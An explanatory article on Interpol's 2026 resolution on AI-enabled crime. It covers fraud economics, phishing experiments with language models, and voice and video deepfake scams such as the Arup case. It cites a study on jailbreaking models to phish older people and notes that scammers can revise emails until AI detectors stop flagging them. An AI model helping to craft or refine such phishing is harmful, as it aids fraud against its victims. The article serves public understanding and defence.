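# Interpol's December 2026 warning and resolution on AI in crime and terrorism

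## Interpol and the warning of December 2026

Interpol is the organisation through which the police forces of 196 member countries exchange information. On 3 December 2026, two of its directors warned at a press briefing in Hong Kong that artificial intelligence (AI) is making several kinds of crime easier. Neal Jetton, who heads its cybercrime work, spoke about fraud and the hacking of computer networks. María del Carmen Muñoz González, the director of counter-terrorism, spoke about propaganda and recruitment. Both also described AI as a tool for the police.

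Interpol's members, meeting in the city for their yearly General Assembly, adopted a resolution on AI-enabled crime and terrorism the same day. It recommends closer police cooperation, more intelligence sharing and joint work with technology companies and AI developers, according to *香江畔共绘全球安全“同心圆”* (奚 and 肖, 2026), a round-up for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

### Interpol's structure

Interpol dates from 1923. According to the Hong Kong Police Force, it links law enforcement agencies worldwide, gives them operational and technical support, and serves as a hub for information on transnational and organised crime. Interpol cannot arrest suspects; only the police of the country where a suspect is located can do that, under that country's law.

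The permanent staff form the General Secretariat, which has its headquarters in Lyon and a second base in Singapore, where the cybercrime directorate works. Each member country runs a national central bureau, an office of its own police that communicates with the secretariat and the other bureaus. INTERPOL's *Innovation and enhanced data sharing key to countering emerging security threats* calls these bureaus "crucial hubs". If a detective in Brazil needs to know who owns a phone number in Thailand, the detective asks the Brazilian bureau, which asks the Thai bureau, and the Thai police decide under Thai law whether to answer. Hong Kong, as part of China, has a sub-bureau of the Chinese bureau.

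Many of the secretariat's officers are on loan from national forces. Jetton comes from the US Secret Service, and Toshinobu Yasuhira, who heads the innovation centre in Singapore, comes from Japan's National Police Agency, according to an AFP report in Arab News, *Interpol backroom warriors fight cyber criminals ‘weaponizing’ AI* (2026). Interpol also partners with private firms in finance, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency tracing.

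Members send many of their messages to each other as notices, which are colour-coded alerts or requests for information. The best known is the Red Notice, which concerns a wanted person. The newest is the Silver Notice, which helps police trace criminals' assets across borders.

Interpol also coordinates joint operations, in which many police forces target one kind of crime over the same period. Operation First Light, which ran from January to April 2026 in 97 countries and territories, led to 5,811 arrests and the interception of $293 million, according to INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026). National police made the arrests. Such totals combine the results of all the participating forces, so they depend on how each force counts.

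### The 94th General Assembly

The General Assembly is Interpol's supreme governing body. Its delegates, appointed by governments, meet once a year to decide general policy, resources, working methods and finances (INTERPOL, 2026). Its decisions take the form of resolutions. The secretariat can act directly on resolutions about Interpol's own tools, but those about policing inside member countries are mostly recommendations.

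The 94th session ran from 30 November to 3 December 2026. Around 740 delegates from some 160 countries attended, according to Media OutReach Newswire's press release *Hong Kong hosts INTERPOL General Assembly for the first time* (2026). Roughly three dozen of Interpol's 196 members therefore sent no delegation. China had hosted the Assembly twice before, but never in Hong Kong.

AI was one of six subjects that Interpol listed on the agenda. The others were organised crime, new policing capabilities, the hunt for fugitives, the Silver Notice and the protection of child victims. On the opening day, delegates voted unanimously to make the Silver Notice permanent after a pilot that began in January 2025, making it the first new category of notice in more than 20 years. On the last day, they endorsed the resolution on AI, as well as a common framework for catching fugitives, revised quality standards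 for the national central bureaus and stronger safeguards for children, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026). In its closing statement, INTERPOL (2026) put child victims and fugitives ahead of AI. The AI resolution was one item in a full week of business, and it drew press attention partly because of its subject.

### Terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, a kind of generative AI that reads and writes text. Where a model runs matters to the police. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can look for signs of abuse and close an account. The maker of an open-weight model cannot watch or cut off its use, because anyone can download the model and run it themselves.

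A deepfake is generated or altered audio, images or video that passes for a real person. One way to make a deepfake is voice cloning, which generates speech in a particular person's voice from a recorded sample.

These frauds rely mostly on social engineering, Interpol's broad term for techniques that exploit a person's trust to obtain money or confidential information. In phishing, a fraudster sends messages that appear to come from a trusted sender to get money, passwords or access to a system. In a phone scam, or telecom fraud, the fraudster calls or messages the victim while posing as a relative, an official or a company. A romance scam takes longer because the fraudster builds a fake relationship before asking for money or proposing an investment. Some of this work happens in scam centres, where workers run online fraud in shifts. Many of these workers are trafficking victims whom the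 operators hold by force.

AI-enabled crime is the loosest of the terms. It means crime committed partly with AI, and usage differs on how large AI's part must be. When INTERPOL (2026) announced a report on Africa in August 2026, the headline described AI as "linked to" more than half of cybercrime, while the first sentence described it as "enabling" 55 per cent of reported cases. These claims differ, since a swindler who has a chatbot correct the spelling of a letter has committed a crime linked to AI but could have sent the letter anyway. The subject of the resolution is also worded inconsistently. The agenda gave it as AI-enabled crime and terrorism, but Interpol's closing statement gave it as AI-enabled *cybercrime* and terrorism, which, read strictly, might exclude a telephone call in a cloned voice.

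### What the officials said

The fullest account of the briefing in an established newspaper is *通过多项决议加强合作应对人工智能衍生犯罪* in Legal Daily, a Chinese state paper that covers law and policing. Jetton told reporters that AI has lowered the barrier to cybercrime and that cybercrime causes enormous losses worldwide. He expected all kinds of cybercrime and fraud to increase as AI spreads. He added that Interpol is taking several measures, including operations against AI-facilitated crime.

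A barrier here is a skill or a sum of money that a would-be offender lacks. A language model can write a letter for someone whose English is poor, or code for someone who cannot program. Experiments and cases can test Jetton's claim that the barrier has fallen. The forecast that crime will rise as a result also depends on things besides AI, such as how banks, telephone companies and the public respond. Legal Daily's account has no figures for either the claim or the forecast.

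Jetton also said that AI increasingly enables fraudsters to run phone scams and romance scams, according to Adam (2026), *Interpol warns AI fuels scams, terror as members back new resolution*, an article on the small Hong Kong news site China Labour Bulletin Board. This is a weaker source, but it matches Legal Daily on the points that both cover, including the nationality of the officer who chairs Interpol's group of cybercrime experts, which is some reason to trust the rest.

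The other remark was about recent cyberattacks in Hong Kong. Jetton warned that penetration testing with AI can find the weaknesses of a network very quickly. Penetration testing means attacking a system to learn where it is vulnerable, and criminals can use the same tools as defenders. Faster discovery leaves defenders less time to repair a flaw, usually by installing an update, before an attacker gets in. Jetton advised installing updates promptly and requiring multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of the password. Security staff have heard this advice for years, and it makes sense if attackers are using known methods faster.

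Muñoz González said that terrorist organisations can now use AI to help with propaganda and recruitment, for example by making extremist images and videos in large numbers. According to Adam, she added that they also use it to target audiences online. As an example of police work, she described how officers from 11 countries were using AI to sort more than 100,000 images when they came across an extremist group that was recruiting young people online and planning to attack a school in Southeast Asia. Neither account describes the group itself using AI.

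She used that operation to argue for AI as a police tool. Amir (2026) had already reported it in September, in *Interpol uses AI to identify 126 terrorists by analyzing over 100,000 images*. Jetton used Project RAPID, which INTERPOL's *Spotlight Cybercrime Innovation* describes as Hong Kong police software that finds phishing sites so that officers can have them taken down.

*香港調查網絡罪案經驗豐富* (2026), a news item from the Hong Kong government's Information Services Department, confirms that Jetton met the press that day and reports his praise for the host city's investigators and their forensic work. It does not mention AI.

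### Earlier warnings in 2026

Interpol had said most of this before. In February Jetton told AFP that criminals' "weaponization" of AI was "the biggest threat we're seeing", as Arab News reported. The volume of attacks worried him most. He also said that people with little skill can buy ready-made hacking and scamming tools on the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers and search engines do not reach. The same report described cloned voices and faces of well-known people endorsing fraudulent investments.

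In a threat assessment that followed in March, INTERPOL (2026) said that fraud using AI was 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods and warned of "agentic" AI, systems that can plan and carry out a whole fraud campaign by themselves. A report on cybercrime in Asia and the South Pacific came out in June. Online scams and phishing made up the largest number of reported cases, according to Tan's *Stronger responses against cybercrime needed* (2026). Jetton told the Singapore broadcaster CNA, in an interview about that report, that AI is "not necessarily creating brand new crime types" but increases the scale, scope and efficiency of existing ones (*AI supercharging online scams across Asia, warns Interpol's cybercrime chief*, 2026). He used stronger wording in August, when the report on Africa came out, saying that AI "is automating every stage of a cyberattack".

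Bjørn Watne, Interpol's chief information security officer, who protects the organisation's own systems, gave the most measured version on 1 October in an interview with the American broadcaster CNBC at a technology conference in Singapore. RYT9's Thai report, *อินเตอร์โพลเตือน AI ทำให้ภัยคุกคามไซเบอร์รุนแรงขึ้น*, summarises the interview. In his view, AI is improving existing criminal techniques more than revolutionising them, and it mainly adds speed and scale. Scammers can target many victims at once, and better translation and more convincing digital identities make it harder to tell real messages from false ones.

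He concluded that companies need not defend everything at once. A firm should first work out which of its assets matter most and who would want to steal or disrupt them, then study how those people operate and fit its defences to that. This is sensible advice if attackers mostly keep to known methods, but less so if they keep gaining new ones through AI.

Watne made an exception for agentic AI, which worried him because a system that acts on a user's behalf can do physical harm when it goes wrong, for instance in a driverless vehicle. Yasuhira had raised a related problem in February, when he asked whether the police should arrest the people who programmed an AI system, the people who used it, or the AI itself if it acts beyond human control. Both men were thinking of accidents and loss of control as much as of crime, and neither theme appears in the published accounts of the December briefing.

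The briefing in Hong Kong added to these statements the shrinking time for repairs and discussed terrorism alongside fraud. It also included two ideas that Interpol's officials tend not to separate, that AI lowers barriers to crime and that it adds speed and scale. If AI lowers barriers, people who could not have committed fraud before will now do so, and the police should be meeting more first-time offenders with little skill. Existing groups will reach more victims with the same staff if AI adds speed and scale. Both can be true, and both would increase the number of crimes, but breaking up a few large syndicates would do much more good in the second case.

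## How AI changes the costs and returns of fraud

A fraudster has to find targets, make contact, keep a conversation going, get the victim to pay and then move the money out of reach of banks and police. AI reduces the cost of some of these tasks much more than others. Depending on the task, it either makes fraud easier for newcomers to enter or helps existing groups operate at a larger scale.

### The stages of a fraud

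AI adds little to finding targets for a mass mailing, which needs only a list of addresses. It helps more with spear phishing, phishing tailored to a single recipient, because the fraudster has to research each person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) did this by hand for four people, spending on average more than 23 minutes per person collecting information and another 10 writing the email. Their software did both for about four cents. It produced accurate and useful profiles in 88 per cent of cases and picked the wrong person in 4 per cent.

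Writing the first message takes language skills and some sense of what an ordinary email looks like, and AI replaces those skills. Bad spelling used to give many frauds away, but Arab News lists perfectly spelled phishing emails among the changes Interpol's staff now have to deal with. AI also lets fraudsters write in languages they do not speak or telephone in a cloned voice. Sending the message was already close to free. The main expense is new web domains, which fraudsters keep buying because spam filters block overused ones. Heiding and colleagues estimate this expense at about one cent per email.

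Conversation with the victim takes the most labour in a scam. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler et al., 2025) sorts online scams by how long that conversation lasts. A fake prize or parcel fee needs one or a few urgent messages. Fake technical support needs a person on the line until the victim hands over a password or a first payment. Both kinds tend to bring in less than $2,000 per victim. Frauds that build trust over weeks or months, such as those in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), can bring in tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. A language model can write the replies at any hour and in many languages, so the fraudster doesn't need to know the victim's language or pay people to write.

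Some elaborate frauds were always possible but took too much work to use on ordinary people. The software engineer Manish Goregaokar gives an example in the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*. A fake company invites a programmer to several interviews, asks them to sign a confidentiality agreement and steals their email password on the signing page. None of this requires AI, as Goregaokar points out, but the website, the interviews and reading the victim's email afterwards used to take many hours of work.

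AI helps fraudsters least with collecting the money. The victim has to make a payment that a bank may refuse, and the fraudster has to receive it without being caught. Herley (2012) observed in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that criminals can steal passwords by the million but need mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts, to empty the victims' accounts. Patrick McKenzie, the host of Complex Systems, describes how bank staff look for such transfers and how the rules force criminals to identify themselves or an accomplice. Many scammers therefore ask for gift cards or cryptocurrency. AI can write the advertisement that recruits a mule, but the mule still has to hold the account and risk arrest.

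An amateur with a chatbot can write to a thousand strangers and still have no safe way to receive their money. Gift cards and cryptocurrency partly solve this problem, but mostly for small sums or with victims who will follow odd instructions. Established groups already have money mules and launderers, so they can profit straight away when messages become easier to produce. This is a reason to expect AI to enlarge existing operations more than it creates new ones, at least in frauds that depend on large bank transfers.

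### Profit per contact

A simple formula shows why a fall in costs can matter so much:

profit per contact = p·v − c

Here p is the chance that the person pays, v is the amount the fraudster takes if they do, and c is the cost of contacting them.

Suppose one in every thousand people a fraudster contacts pays, and each payer loses $400. The average contact then brings in 40 cents. If each contact costs 50 cents, the fraudster loses $100 per 1,000 contacts. If AI cuts that cost to 2 cents, the fraudster makes $380. The fraud becomes profitable even though the message is no more convincing and the victims are no richer.

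The fraudster breaks even when p equals c divided by v. If each contact costs 50 cents, one person in every 800 has to pay, but at 2 cents, one in 20,000 is enough. It therefore becomes worth contacting groups that fraudsters used to leave alone because too few people in them would pay, such as speakers of a small language.

AI can also raise p by making the message more persuasive, or v by keeping up the deception for longer. Interpol's estimate that fraud using AI is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods reflects all three quantities together. Laundering reduces the profit, since mules and brokers take a share. If they keep half of the $400 in the example, the profit from the 1,000 cheap contacts falls from $380 to $180.

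### Why scammers told implausible stories

The formula gives every contact the same cost, but in many frauds the cost arises only when someone replies. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this to explain why scammers keep sending emails that offer a share of a stolen African fortune, even though the story is so notorious that most people laugh at it. On one website that collects such emails, Herley found that 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 per cent named some other West African country. Since the stories are invented, the scammers could as easily have named a country outside the region.

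Herley answers that the implausible story saves the scammer work. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but each reply starts hours of correspondence, and the person may still back out. A story that only a very trusting person would believe puts off people who would otherwise reply and later back out.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an absurd letter draws 20 replies and 2 payments of $2,000 each, while a plausible letter draws 500 replies and 5 payments of the same size. If each correspondence costs $40 in labour, the absurd letter earns $3,200 and the plausible one loses $10,000. If a language model cuts the cost to $1, the absurd letter earns $3,980 and the plausible one earns $9,500. The plausible letter is more profitable when each correspondence costs less than $12.50.

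Herley generalized the argument by treating the scammer's choice as a sorting problem, like a medical test. Let d be the share of people who would pay, G the net gain from each of them and C the cost of pursuing someone who would not. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). For example, if one person in a hundred would pay, G must be more than 99 times C.

Otherwise the scammer has to be selective, and should stop adding targets at the point where the extra share of payers reached, divided by the extra share of non-payers let in, falls to

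((1 − d)/d) × (C/G)

The higher this number, the choosier the scammer must be. In one of Herley's examples, a tenth of the population would pay, the gain is nine times the cost, and the scammer can tell a payer from a non-payer nine times out of ten. The number is then 1, and the scammer does best by pursuing 82 per cent of the payers and 18 per cent of everyone else. If payers become ten times rarer, the number rises to 11 and the scammer should pursue only about a third of them, because finding the rest would cost too much.

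This protection disappears if the cost of a wasted conversation also falls to a tenth. The number then drops back to about 1, and roughly four in five payers are again worth pursuing. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) drew this conclusion in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, soon after chatbots became popular. They thought the labour of persuading people had always limited scams more than the number of replies had. They expected one scammer with a laptop to run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, using subtler stories that more people would believe. A language model's tendency to confidently make things up, a fault in most uses, would help scammers.

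Herley's theory rests on a model and a count of letters, with no figures for what absurd and plausible letters actually earn. His description of the ideal target as gullible may also mislead. The blog flyingpenguin, in a reply to the paper, cites earlier research by the linguist Ottenheimer, who found that the victims of these letters were mainly well-educated Westerners such as professors, doctors and bankers. That counts against the idea that victims are simple-minded, but the sorting argument still holds, because the letter only has to put off people who will not pay, whatever their education.

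Many scams are absurd because labour is expensive, and an absurd message deters replies from people unlikely to fall for it. Once a scammer can afford to answer everyone, there is less reason to send a message that looks like a scam, so absurdity becomes a less reliable warning sign for the public.

### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Researchers have tested a scam's first message far more than the conversation that follows, because they can send an email and count the clicks. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and divided them at random into four groups. In the group sent an ordinary spam email, edited until it got past the filters, 12 per cent clicked on the link. The rate was 54 per cent for an email by human experts, 54 per cent for emails that AI researched and wrote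 by itself, and 56 per cent for AI emails that a person had checked. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), has the same rates.

Each group had about 25 members, so 54 per cent is 13 or 14 people. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, an invitation to join a research project, while the AI wrote a separate one for each recipient. The result shows that automated emails could do as well as a good general one, but not that AI matched an expert who had studied each target.

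For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California and sent each of them between one and three AI-written phishing emails, 268 in all. Twelve people (11 per cent) clicked, or about one for every 22 emails. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, and getting several messages within a few days may have made them more careful than usual. No group received human-written emails, so the test shows that AI-written phishing fools some older people, but not whether it fools more of them than ordinary phishing does.

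In a later and much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's security training. Starting with only email addresses, they found public information on 4,010 people. Small open-weight models on the researchers' own computer turned that information into profiles and then into emails, such as invitations to a conference or seminar. Each email took about 45 seconds and cost 3 cents. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote personal emails to 100 people, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write.

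The AI's personalised emails had a click rate of 10.0 per cent, about two and a half times the rate for generic emails. The generic emails, which were identical for every recipient, reached 3.7 per cent when AI wrote them and 4.1 per cent when people did. The senior researcher's emails reached 24.2 per cent, more than twice the AI's rate.

The advantage of personalisation is probably smaller than that, because most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the researchers had found nothing online, and these employees clicked less often. Czybik and colleagues also sent the generic AI email to about 300 people about whom they had found public information. Between 5.6 and 7.6 per cent of them clicked, depending on how much information there was. Compared with this group, personalisation raised the click rate by about half, though 300 people give only a rough estimate.

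A larger public profile did not make someone an easier target for these models. Among the people with the most information online, 6.3 per cent clicked on a personalised AI email, barely more than the 5.6 per cent who clicked on the generic one. Czybik and colleagues compared the profiles with the emails and found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift off the subject, while short profiles led to emails that stuck to a few correct facts. People with more information online may also have been more wary to begin with.

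Heiding and colleagues reached 54 per cent in their 2024 experiment using stronger commercial models on people who had signed up to receive emails. Czybik and colleagues reached 10 per cent in 2026 using weaker models on trained staff, whom the university had warned a week earlier. Given these differences, the gap does not mean that AI became worse at phishing. Czybik's team got better profiles in a small trial with ChatGPT, so an attacker willing to use a commercial service could probably do better than 10 per cent. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the team work, also expects higher rates outside such controlled conditions.

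In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-generated emails based on people's public social media posts alongside real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. They found the AI emails less suspicious and more realistic, with an average realism score of 4.17 against 3.77. Seven of the ten most suspicious AI emails had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. These scores are little evidence of how many people would click, because raters who have time to study an email may judge it differently from someone clearing an inbox.

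### What a click is worth

None of these experiments took anyone's money. After a click, a real fraudster still needs the victim to enter a password or approve a payment, and then needs the payment to go through. A higher click rate gives the fraudster more chances to steal, but theft might not rise in proportion. The experiments did not measure whether people who click on AI emails are as likely to go on and pay as those who click on other emails.

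Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for the share of clicks that lead to a payment, so they had to guess when estimating profits. They used 2.35 per cent, the typical share of clicks that end in a sale in legitimate online marketing. They took the gain from each successful fraud to be $136, based on an industry estimate. Under these assumptions, a click is worth about $3.20 on average.

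The table below gives illustrative results from applying that value to the click rates of Czybik and colleagues. It prices the human author's seven minutes at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used, and ignores the small costs of sending.

| Type of email | Click rate | Income per email | Cost per email | Profit per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, by AI | 10.0% | $0.32 | $0.03 | $0.29 |
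| Personal, by a human | 24.2% | $0.77 | $0.64 | $0.13 |
| Generic, by AI | 3.7% | $0.12 | almost nothing | $0.12 |
| Generic, by a human | 4.1% | $0.13 | almost nothing | $0.13 |

The human's emails get the most clicks, but the AI's earn more than twice as much each, and the AI can send thousands a day. The AI's emails still earn more if far fewer clicks lead to a payment. At 0.6 per cent, the lowest rate that Heiding and colleagues considered, the AI's personal emails earn about 5 cents each, while the human's lose 44 cents. The ranking is more reliable than the amounts, because the estimates for every type of email depend on the same uncertain guess about the share of clicks that lead to a payment.

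The table leaves out the cost of the work that follows a click and the cost of the software. Heiding and colleagues also left out the first, and warned that their profit estimates are probably too high as a result. They estimated that building a system like theirs takes 260 hours of skilled work, worth about $16,000, so a fraudster would have to target around 10,000 people before making a profit. That is a barrier for beginners, but the ready-made tools that Jetton described to AFP lower it because many buyers can share the cost of development.

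### Filters, banks, wariness and competition

Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt their emails from its spam filter during the experiment. When they tested the filter separately, it flagged 1 of 3,949 emails. The emails read like normal correspondence, and many filters work by matching text from earlier messages, which fails when every message is different. Filters can still use other clues, such as sender names and web domains, which fraudsters reuse. The researchers noted that their own sender names would have given them away.

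Language models can also help recipients spot fraud. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to judge how suspicious a set of emails was, it identified 97 per cent of the 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, far too few to show how often such a filter would block real mail. Even a low error rate is a nuisance in an office that receives thousands of messages a day. Heiding and Lermen add that fraudsters can run their drafts through the same models and rewrite them until the models no longer flag them.

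Banks can stop a fraud after the deception has succeeded. A retired physician of 85, one of the twelve people who clicked in the 2025 experiment, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. In the formula, a bank that blocks half of all fraudulent payments halves p, however persuasive the messages are. A better chatbot helps the fraudster after a blocked transfer only if it can persuade the victim to try another route.

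Public wariness also lowers p, but fraudsters adapt to it. At Braunschweig, two training campaigns in 2024 had click rates of 5.3 and 7.0 per cent, against about 4 per cent for the generic emails in the later experiment. Staff may have learned from the training, but more of them may also have been on holiday during the experiment. Spokoyny and colleagues argue that better filters and warier users have pushed some scammers towards slow frauds that build trust first. Labour used to limit these frauds, and it is the cost that AI reduces most.

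AI also lowers the cost of conversation for defenders. Herley suggested in 2012 that they could make a scam unprofitable by flooding it with plausible people who never pay. Volunteers were already doing this by hand for fun, and AI can now do it in bulk. Spokoyny and colleagues built a system that plays the victim, mainly to collect evidence, and kept one scammer talking for 28 days. In August 2026 SC Media reported that Ariana Mirian of the company BeeSafe AI had followed more than 1,000 such conversations, which lasted seven or eight days on average. The tactic hurts scammers who pay people to type, but it will hurt them less as they automate their own side, because a wasted conversation will then cost them almost nothing.

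Scammers also compete with each other. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, compared phishing to fishing in waters open to anyone. As long as phishing pays better than other work, more people take it up and existing phishers work harder. They share a limited pool of money, and victims who lose some of it guard the rest more carefully. The average return falls until phishers earn no more than they could elsewhere. Herley told Dark Reading that phishing pays like other low-skill jobs.

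On this theory, a tool that makes phishing cheaper benefits its first users only briefly. Newcomers arrive, the average return falls to match the new, lower cost, and total takings fall because too many scammers are targeting the same pool of victims. The fall in total takings depends on the pool staying the same size. AI may enlarge it by helping scammers reach people in languages that few of them spoke and tell more convincing stories. Total takings could then rise even while each scammer earns less.

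Herley and Florêncio also read growing numbers of phishing emails as a sign that the senders were struggling, like trawlers that have to stay at sea longer to fill their nets. A rise in the volume of attacks, which is what worries Jetton most, is therefore weak evidence that fraud has become more profitable, although it still leaves recipients with more messages to deal with.

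## Phone scams with cloned voices and faces

A phone call puts more pressure on a victim than an email because the caller can demand an immediate answer. AI can now imitate the voice of the person the caller claims to be and, on a video call, their face.

### How cloning works

Voice cloning takes two steps, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025). An encoder, a neural network trained on the speech of many people, turns a sample of one person's voice into a list of numbers. These numbers describe the voice's recognisable qualities, such as pitch and timbre, but not the words spoken. A decoder then generates new speech with those qualities. Because the networks have already learned from other speakers how voices vary, they need only a short sample of a new voice. By 2023 a few seconds to a few minutes of audio were enough, according to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection*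 (2023).

To find speakers who sound alike, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, represented each voice as a list of just 192 numbers. They scored each pair of lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite ones. The closest match they found for a speaker scored 0.6 on average.

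The decoder can start from text that the fraudster types, which it turns into a recording, or from another person's speech, in which case the software keeps the words and replaces the voice. Engineers were working on this second technique, called voice conversion, some 65 years before today's deepfakes.

In January 2024 tens of thousands of American voters received a recorded call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in a primary election. A magician had made the audio for $150. A recording was enough for a message nobody expected to discuss, but it cannot answer questions, and a mother whose son rings for money will ask where he is. With live voice conversion, the fraudster can answer her simply by talking, while software converts the speech in short pieces and plays each one a moment later. Alternatively, a language model can write the replies for a cloned voice to speak,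 with no human caller.

Software that replaces a face in a video call has to find the fraudster's face in every frame, work out its angle and expression, and draw the impersonated person's face over it in the same position. It can fail when the head turns far to one side or a hand passes in front of the face. The voice needs its own software, and the lip movements have to match the voice. Fraudsters can avoid most of these difficulties by playing a prepared video.

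### The main scripts

In the relative-in-trouble script, the caller claims to be a son or grandchild who needs bail money or medical fees. *Hong Kong police arrest 61 in crackdown on phone scams* (Yau, 2026) describes a July 2026 operation in which police dealt with ten such cases. The callers told 22 elderly people to hand over the cash in person.

In the "Guess who I am" scam, the caller greets the victim like an old friend but gives no name, and asks the victim to guess who is calling. The caller then adopts whatever name the victim offers and later asks for money. The caller doesn't have to imitate anyone because the victim chooses a person the voice could belong to.

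Some scammers pose as police or other authorities and tell victims they are under suspicion. A leaflet from FMLIT (2025), a taskforce of Hong Kong police and banks, describes a postgraduate student who lost over HK$1 million to callers in fake police uniforms. With AI, scammers can impersonate specific officials. In 2022 Thai police warned that gangs were turning footage of real officers into fake video calls, according to INTERPOL's *Forged Realities*, a study of Southeast Asia. Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise*, reports that a Zoom call with a fake prime minister of Singapore helped scammers take US$3.8 million from one man.

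A scammer posing as an executive tells an employee to make an urgent and usually secret payment. In 2025 an employee of a multinational company paid fraudsters who had used deepfakes of its chief executive and lawyer. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong helped recover more than $499,000 of the money.

Voice cloning helps a scammer most when the victim knows the real person's voice, and adds little when the caller poses as an unknown police officer or bank clerk. Hong Kong police recorded 683 cases of callers pretending to be officials in 2020 and 509 "guess who" cases, in which the caller poses as someone the victim knows, according to the Hong Kong government's *The number of Online and Telephone Fraud Cases* (2023). "Guess who" cases had tripled to 1,540 by 2022, before cheap cloning became widespread.

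### Can people hear the difference?

Barrington and colleagues used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from two short samples per person. The clips averaged about five seconds.

In their first experiment, 304 people listened to pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody had told them that some of the voices were artificial. When a real clip was paired with a clone of the same speaker, the median participant judged them to be the same person 83 per cent of the time. The median was 100 per cent for two real clips of one speaker, and 11 per cent for real clips of two people chosen because they sound alike.

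Another 300 people heard single clips, half of them clones, and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones. Longer clips made the task somewhat easier.

At these rates, suspicion based on sound alone is weak evidence that a voice is cloned. If ten in every 1,000 urgent calls used a cloned voice, a listener would suspect six of them, but also about 323 of the 990 genuine calls.

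The participants did not know the speakers, and people may do better with their own child's voice. The test was otherwise easier than a real call, because the sound was clear, the listeners were calm, and those in the second experiment knew that some voices were fake. Barrington and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which people were right 70, 73 and 80 per cent of the time. Those studies used older cloning methods, so the lower figure in this study probably reflects better clones, although the tests also differed in other ways.

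Later work found much the same. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, people did not rate clones as more human than real voices overall, but they tended to call clones human. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that after brief training, listeners' brains responded differently to real and artificial voices, but the listeners were no better at telling them apart. The researchers hope longer, more specialised training could teach people to use that difference.

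Software does not yet reliably detect cloned voices. Some detectors look for a watermark, a hidden signal that the cloning service adds to its output, so they miss clones made with software that adds none. Others look for statistical irregularities in the sound, but telephone networks compress speech and cut off its highest frequencies, which can remove the details these detectors need. Most detectors examine finished recordings, and Barrington and colleagues describe detection during a live call as a significant technical challenge.

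According to *Forged Realities*, Singapore's police have bought a detection tool that can work in real time, while some other forces in the region rely on free tools that are not very accurate. The study does not include error rates for phone calls. Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if clones are rare. In the example above, one that was right 95 per cent of the time would catch nine or ten clones and wrongly flag about 50 genuine callers.

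### The Arup video conference

The victim of the best-known fraud involving a fake executive was the British engineering and design firm Arup, in Hong Kong in January 2024. In the middle of the month, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction. According to the South China Morning Post, the message appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video conference and saw what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

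The fraudsters had faked everyone else at the meeting using publicly available footage, police told Harvey Kong of the South China Morning Post. The fake finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions for transfers and ended it in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. The fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more credible. Over a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts.

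Police concluded that the fraudsters had recorded the conference in advance, according to *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the Hong Kong government's June 2024 reply to a legislator. The employee therefore had no real conversation with them during the meeting. The fraudsters ended it on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message. An unexpected question during the meeting, or a phone call to the real finance chief, would probably have exposed them.

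Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, according to HRD's *Firm targeted by HK$200-million deepfake incident in Hong Kong revealed*. The company said the loss had not affected its financial stability and that nobody had broken into its systems. Police were still investigating in June 2024.

By then another company had lost money in a similar way. In May 2024 an employee of a trading firm spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake finance chief, who ordered a transfer of almost HK$4 million. The two cases were among only three deepfake frauds that Hong Kong police had recorded since they began counting them separately in 2023. In the third, a gang had used face-swapping software to take out HK$200,000 in loans in other people's names.

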